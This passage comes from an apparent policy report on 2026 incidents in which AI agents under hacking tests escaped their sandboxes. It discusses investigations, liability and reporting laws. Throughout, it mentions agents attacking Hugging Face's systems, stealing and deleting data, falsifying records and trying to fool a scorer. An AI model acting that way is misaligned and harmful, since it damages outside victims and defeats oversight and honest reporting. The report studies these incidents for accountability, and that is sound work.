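Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days on site, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI twice invited them back, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had interacted with the main message board. The investigators took no payment, though they used free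 computing worth an estimated $400,000.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also say they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

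Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Both sides can agree to extend the first term of eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The agreement was useful even before the investigation began, because Anthropic found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

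METR had published no findings from that investigation by early December. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November, so METR probably needed an extension or is still preparing its report.

**Three kinds of outside investigation**

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | US National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI invited them | Anthropic signed an agreement | The board, under federal law |
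| Scope | 18 days and seven agreed questions | Four incidents, with transcripts from a wider period | Whatever the board considers relevant to the accident |
| Access to staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Employees may share confidential information | Interviews, backed by the power to issue subpoenas |
| Published findings | 26 August, with OpenAI able to redact | None by early December | The board publishes, and companies have no veto |

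METR's other work at Anthropic suggests that generous access may not produce an equally open report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.

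Anthropic's redactions became much heavier once METR had seen more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about escapes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what was missing. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions, so they have to trust both organisations more than they would if the evidence were public.

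The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, depends much less on goodwill. After an air accident, it can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena evidence. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually help with the technical work, but the board reaches its own conclusions. It can't fine a company or order it to change anything. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which reduces the problem of blame because an airline has less to fear from a thorough investigation.

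The board investigates transport accidents, but no American agency does the same for AI. Some officials did have authority over OpenAI. IST reports that a congressional subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. But attorneys general look for violations of the law, so a company facing them has good reason to let its lawyers decide what staff may say. Their involvement may get evidence into court but make employees less willing to volunteer it.

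### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff often have to report bad news to managers, so their departures matter when judging how well a company learns. Several events at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack worried critics, but the meaning of each is disputed or unclear.

OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. The entry classifies the change as a hazard, but this deserves little weight because the entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, does not represent the OECD's official views and contains no reply from OpenAI. Moving safety specialists into the groups that build and test models might bring warnings to the right people sooner, or it might leave nobody responsible for overall risk. The second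 outcome is a reasonable worry given what happened between May and July.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries more weight than an outsider's because he was well placed to see how the company handled bad news. But it is still one person's overall judgement, and calling the culture "broken" doesn't identify a warning that managers ignored.

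The dismissals bear more directly on outside investigation. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and that the company had objected to the way Korbak did it.

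Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that tests hacking abilities has legitimate secrets, including flaws that other people haven't yet fixed, so dismissing a safety researcher isn't necessarily retaliation.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make learning harder. Employees decide whether to report a problem partly by what they think happened to the last person who did. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR does this for the investigation of Anthropic's incidents, though it doesn't show how freely Anthropic's employees speak.

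### Which conditions for learning are in place

Developers and testers have shown they can learn from a serious escape once they know about it. OpenAI's disclosure led to a disclosure by Anthropic. Anthropic's review exposed Irregular's fault, and Irregular notified other developers within days. AISI published a detailed account of its failure within a week. The nuclear organisations Sagan studied could rarely have been so open, because much of what they knew was classified.

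AI developers and testers are much weaker at learning from near misses. OpenAI did not connect its observations in May and June in time, and Google decided that harmless break-ins weren't worth publishing. No published account describes a shared system for testers at different companies to routinely report such events. Outside investigators still need permission from the company they investigate, and OpenAI used its control over the terms to exclude the questions that matter most here.

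Some of the most important evidence remains inside the companies. Outsiders don't know how many strange events staff report in an ordinary month, how many of those reports lead someone to stop a run, or whether junior employees believe they can stop one safely. An investigator could find out by choosing fifty old alerts at random, including ones that came to nothing, and following each from the person who first saw it to the person who closed it. That would also be a fairer test of Sagan's pessimism than the Hugging Face attack, because after an accident, people tend to focus on the warnings that were missed rather than those that staff acted on.

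## What each view implies for testing, liability and law

Perrow thought society should abandon only some of the technologies prone to normal accidents. He ended *Normal Accidents* with a second chart, which Ohio University's *Book Review* describes. It plots each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. He wanted to abandon technologies with a high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, such as nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some shipping and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

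The chart's first axis counts component-failure accidents as well as normal accidents, so a developer can use the chart without settling whether the Hugging Face attack was a normal accident. But the answer affects how much improvements can reduce a test's risk. "Tolerate and improve" will suit almost any test if escapes are preventable. If they are normal accidents, some risk will remain after every improvement, and the developer has to decide whether the test is worth that risk.

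### Hacking tests on Perrow's chart

Developers use dangerous-capability tests, such as hacking tests, to measure whether a model could do serious harm and to decide how to release it. Abandoning all such tests would also be dangerous, because developers would release models without knowing what the models can do. Perrow's advice on nuclear power has a similar weakness. Ohio University notes that he left out the main harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is diffuse and happens by design. If a country closes its reactors and burns more coal, more people may die, even if it avoids a meltdown.

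Hacking tests belong among the technologies to tolerate and improve if they are judged by the harm so far. Perrow was concerned with technologies that can kill hundreds of people at once, and the published accounts of the 2026 escapes describe no deaths or injuries. But the chart measures potential harm, which grows with the models' hacking skill. Agents that can take over Hugging Face's production systems might also get into a hospital's systems.

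The chart is more useful for comparing kinds of test, because some have much cheaper alternatives than others. If agents need internet access only to install packages, a read-only store of approved software is a cheap alternative, and the developer should abandon the riskier design. A test of whether a model can find and attack targets online has no equally good substitute, so it belongs in the restricted group.

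DNA research offers one precedent for restricting tests. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments it judged more dangerous, and it relaxed them as scientists gained experience. AI testers could set containment by a model's hacking ability, though they would probably have to tighten it over time.

### What a sealed test might miss

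Irregular says controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations" because real attackers use the internet. A test that understates a model's ability could lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. But Irregular doesn't estimate how much a sealed test would miss, and the choice between open and sealed tests depends heavily on that number.

Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that an open test detects it 90% of the time but a sealed test only 70%. Let H be the harm from releasing such a model without recognising the danger. For each model tested, the open test then prevents extra harm of

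0.1 × (0.9 − 0.7) × H = 0.02H

If each open test has a 5% chance of an escape, the test is worth running only if the average escape does less than 0.4H of harm. If the sealed test instead detects the ability 88% of the time, that limit falls to 0.04H. All these figures are invented, but developers could replace some of them with real ones by running both versions of a test on older models whose abilities they already know.

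Testers could also open the connection for only a few runs, after a sealed test has shown that the model is skilled enough to justify it. People could then watch each run closely, which they would need to do because even a few runs can be unsafe. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, ten runs would include nearly one such run on average.

Realistic tests can also cause problems, because a model that expects convincing fakes may treat a real company as fake, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

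### Learning from accidents or regulating the plant

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay bases its advice to learn from such accidents on the response to the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program intended only to measure the network's size. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and a bug made it overload them. Researchers and system administrators, most of them strangers to one another, analysed it through the night and improvised a defence.

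Their success had depended on a few people knowing one another's phone numbers. Experts concluded that somebody needed to be in charge next time, which led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay calls for similar communities to respond quickly when AI agents escape.

The same history is also a reason for caution. CERT began with four part-time workers, some without a background in security, and the essay says that building a wider network of such teams took until 2005. It concedes that society doesn't have that long this time, which weakens the case for accepting escapes while institutions catch up. A response team also can't help a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in, and neither of the two victims Anthropic reached in July had noticed one. And the profession learned from Morris's mistake even though a jury convicted him of a federal crime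 in 1990 for releasing the worm.

Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes computer security, is more concerned with the victims. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares them to people who live downwind of a chemical plant. He argues that governments regulate such plants because the fumes drift over people who never agreed to the risk. By contrast, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had at least chosen to install the product. Mogull expects governments to intervene, probably clumsily, if escapes continue and AI companies can't demonstrate control.

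He treats Hugging Face as a victim with no relationship to OpenAI, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. His argument fits the Irregular incidents better, where one victim's only connection to the test was that it shared a name with a company Irregular's engineers had invented.

Regulation and learning are compatible, and Perrow himself listed chemical plants among the technologies society should tolerate and improve. The two writers disagree more about the victims. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay says society should treat accidents it can understand as "a gift", but it doesn't discuss who should compensate the people harmed.

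### Negligence and strict liability

American courts have two main ways to make a company pay for an accident. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The company must then pay for the resulting harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

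A company can be negligent even if it was no more careless than its competitors. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula. A company should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

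B < PL

Suppose that checking a test's internet connection costs $100 in staff time, and that an unchecked batch of tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. PL is then $1,000, so skipping the check is negligent. Irregular's open connection would be negligent by this standard on almost any plausible numbers, and the fact that four developers all missed it would be a poor defence. The unknown flaws in Artifactory are a harder case, but a court would probably pay less attention to them than to OpenAI's decision to rely on the service as a barrier. Some victims might still get nothing, because courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

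Kierans and colleagues also argue that courts can use voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice. The guidance that Irregular plans to publish on running hacking tests securely could therefore count against a company that never agreed to follow it.

Strict liability is closer to Perrow's theory. Under the usual American definition, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable, highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer that argues no amount of care would have prevented an escape may defeat a negligence claim, but it also supplies part of the argument for strict liability. Courts would have to broaden the definition to cover the 2026 escapes, because agents stole and deleted data but caused no known physical harm.

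The two rules also affect how many tests developers run. Suppose a test is worth $50,000 to a developer but causes an average of $80,000 in harm to other people, even with every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would run the test under negligence, because it would owe nothing for the harm, but would cancel it under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $80,000. People who regard escapes as normal accidents should therefore prefer strict liability, because running fewer tests can prevent harm that extra care can't.

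The main objection is that the public also benefits when a developer discovers a dangerous ability. A developer that pays for all the harm from its tests but receives only part of their benefit may test too little. As a compromise, Kierans and colleagues, one of whom was at Hugging Face, suggest limiting the liability of AI developers in return for certification of their safety practices. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident. A cap might persuade developers to accept inspections, but it wouldn't reduce the damage from an accident, and the victims of a very large one might not recover all their losses.

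### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The suit did not claim negligence or strict liability. Florida's earlier suit, over harm the state attributes to ChatGPT, includes both claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

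California's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" could help it argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or a nuisance. But the state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If it did, and the assurances were misleading, OpenAI could lose on that point even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says the company answered subpoenas with little more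 than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles the company out. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. These steps may count in OpenAI's favour when a judge considers what orders are necessary, but most of them came after the conduct in dispute.

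The fines may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every person OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A binding order to change OpenAI's practices would probably affect its tests more than the fines would.

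Officials elsewhere have also described the attack as a lapse. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, whose state joined others in demanding answers from OpenAI, said the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its model attacked another company.

### What the reporting laws cover

California requires companies to disclose data breaches when someone hacks them, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, no law in force at the time required AI developers to tell the public when their agents hacked someone else.

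SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, does require developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
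- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the 2026 escapes fits the first three. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

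OpenAI arguably had to report the attack, because its agents had falsified records and tried to fool a scorer. A court would have to decide whether trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist counts as subverting a developer's monitoring, and whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Failures in internal testing can therefore count under SB 53, but only if they meet one of these demanding definitions. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report incidents only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they don't have to report an escape by a model below that threshold, however much harm it does.

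The governor signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines critical safety incidents almost exactly as California does, with the same exclusion for evaluations, and its main addition is a shorter deadline.

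**Rules for reporting critical safety incidents**

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal testing | Covered if the event meets the definition | Covered if the event meets the definition |
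| What the public learns | Anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 | Anonymised totals each year, starting in 2028 |

Victims gain no right to sue under the RAISE Act, which New York's attorney general enforces, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

If agents repeated the Hugging Face attack in 2027 and did similar damage, the developer would probably still have no clear duty to report it in either state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thought the law was strong but didn't consider the work finished. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but it isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

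Legislators could instead require a report whenever an agent under test acts on an outside system without permission, whether or not it does harm. That rule would cover most of the 2026 escapes, including Google's. Officials might receive many trivial reports, but they would also learn about near misses that companies now keep private. Both states already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which gives companies less reason to hide incidents.

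### Where each view would start

The views also suggest different targets for regulation. If escapes are preventable, regulators could concentrate on whether test teams perform routine checks. If escapes result from organisational drift, regulators would need access to records of exceptions and closed alerts from before an accident. If training is the main cause, rules for contractors such as Irregular would achieve less than rules for developers, because a contractor can't retrain a client's model.

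By any of the four standards below, a developer could fail without having a single escape.

**What supporters of each view would do**

| View | What they would change first | What they would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes are normal accidents | Separate the runs, remove shared services and stop tests whose possible harm outweighs their value | Continuing a complex, tightly coupled test that has a cheap alternative |
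| Escapes are preventable lapses | Check every connection before a test, and let anyone watching stop it | Skipping a routine check, or punishing someone for a false alarm |
| Organisations drift into escapes | Write down safety limits in advance, and have outsiders review every exception | Extending an exception because nothing bad followed the last one |
| Training is the main cause | Repair training tasks that reward cheating, and reward models for stopping when a task is broken | Releasing or testing a model that tries to leave its sandbox, even if the sandbox holds |
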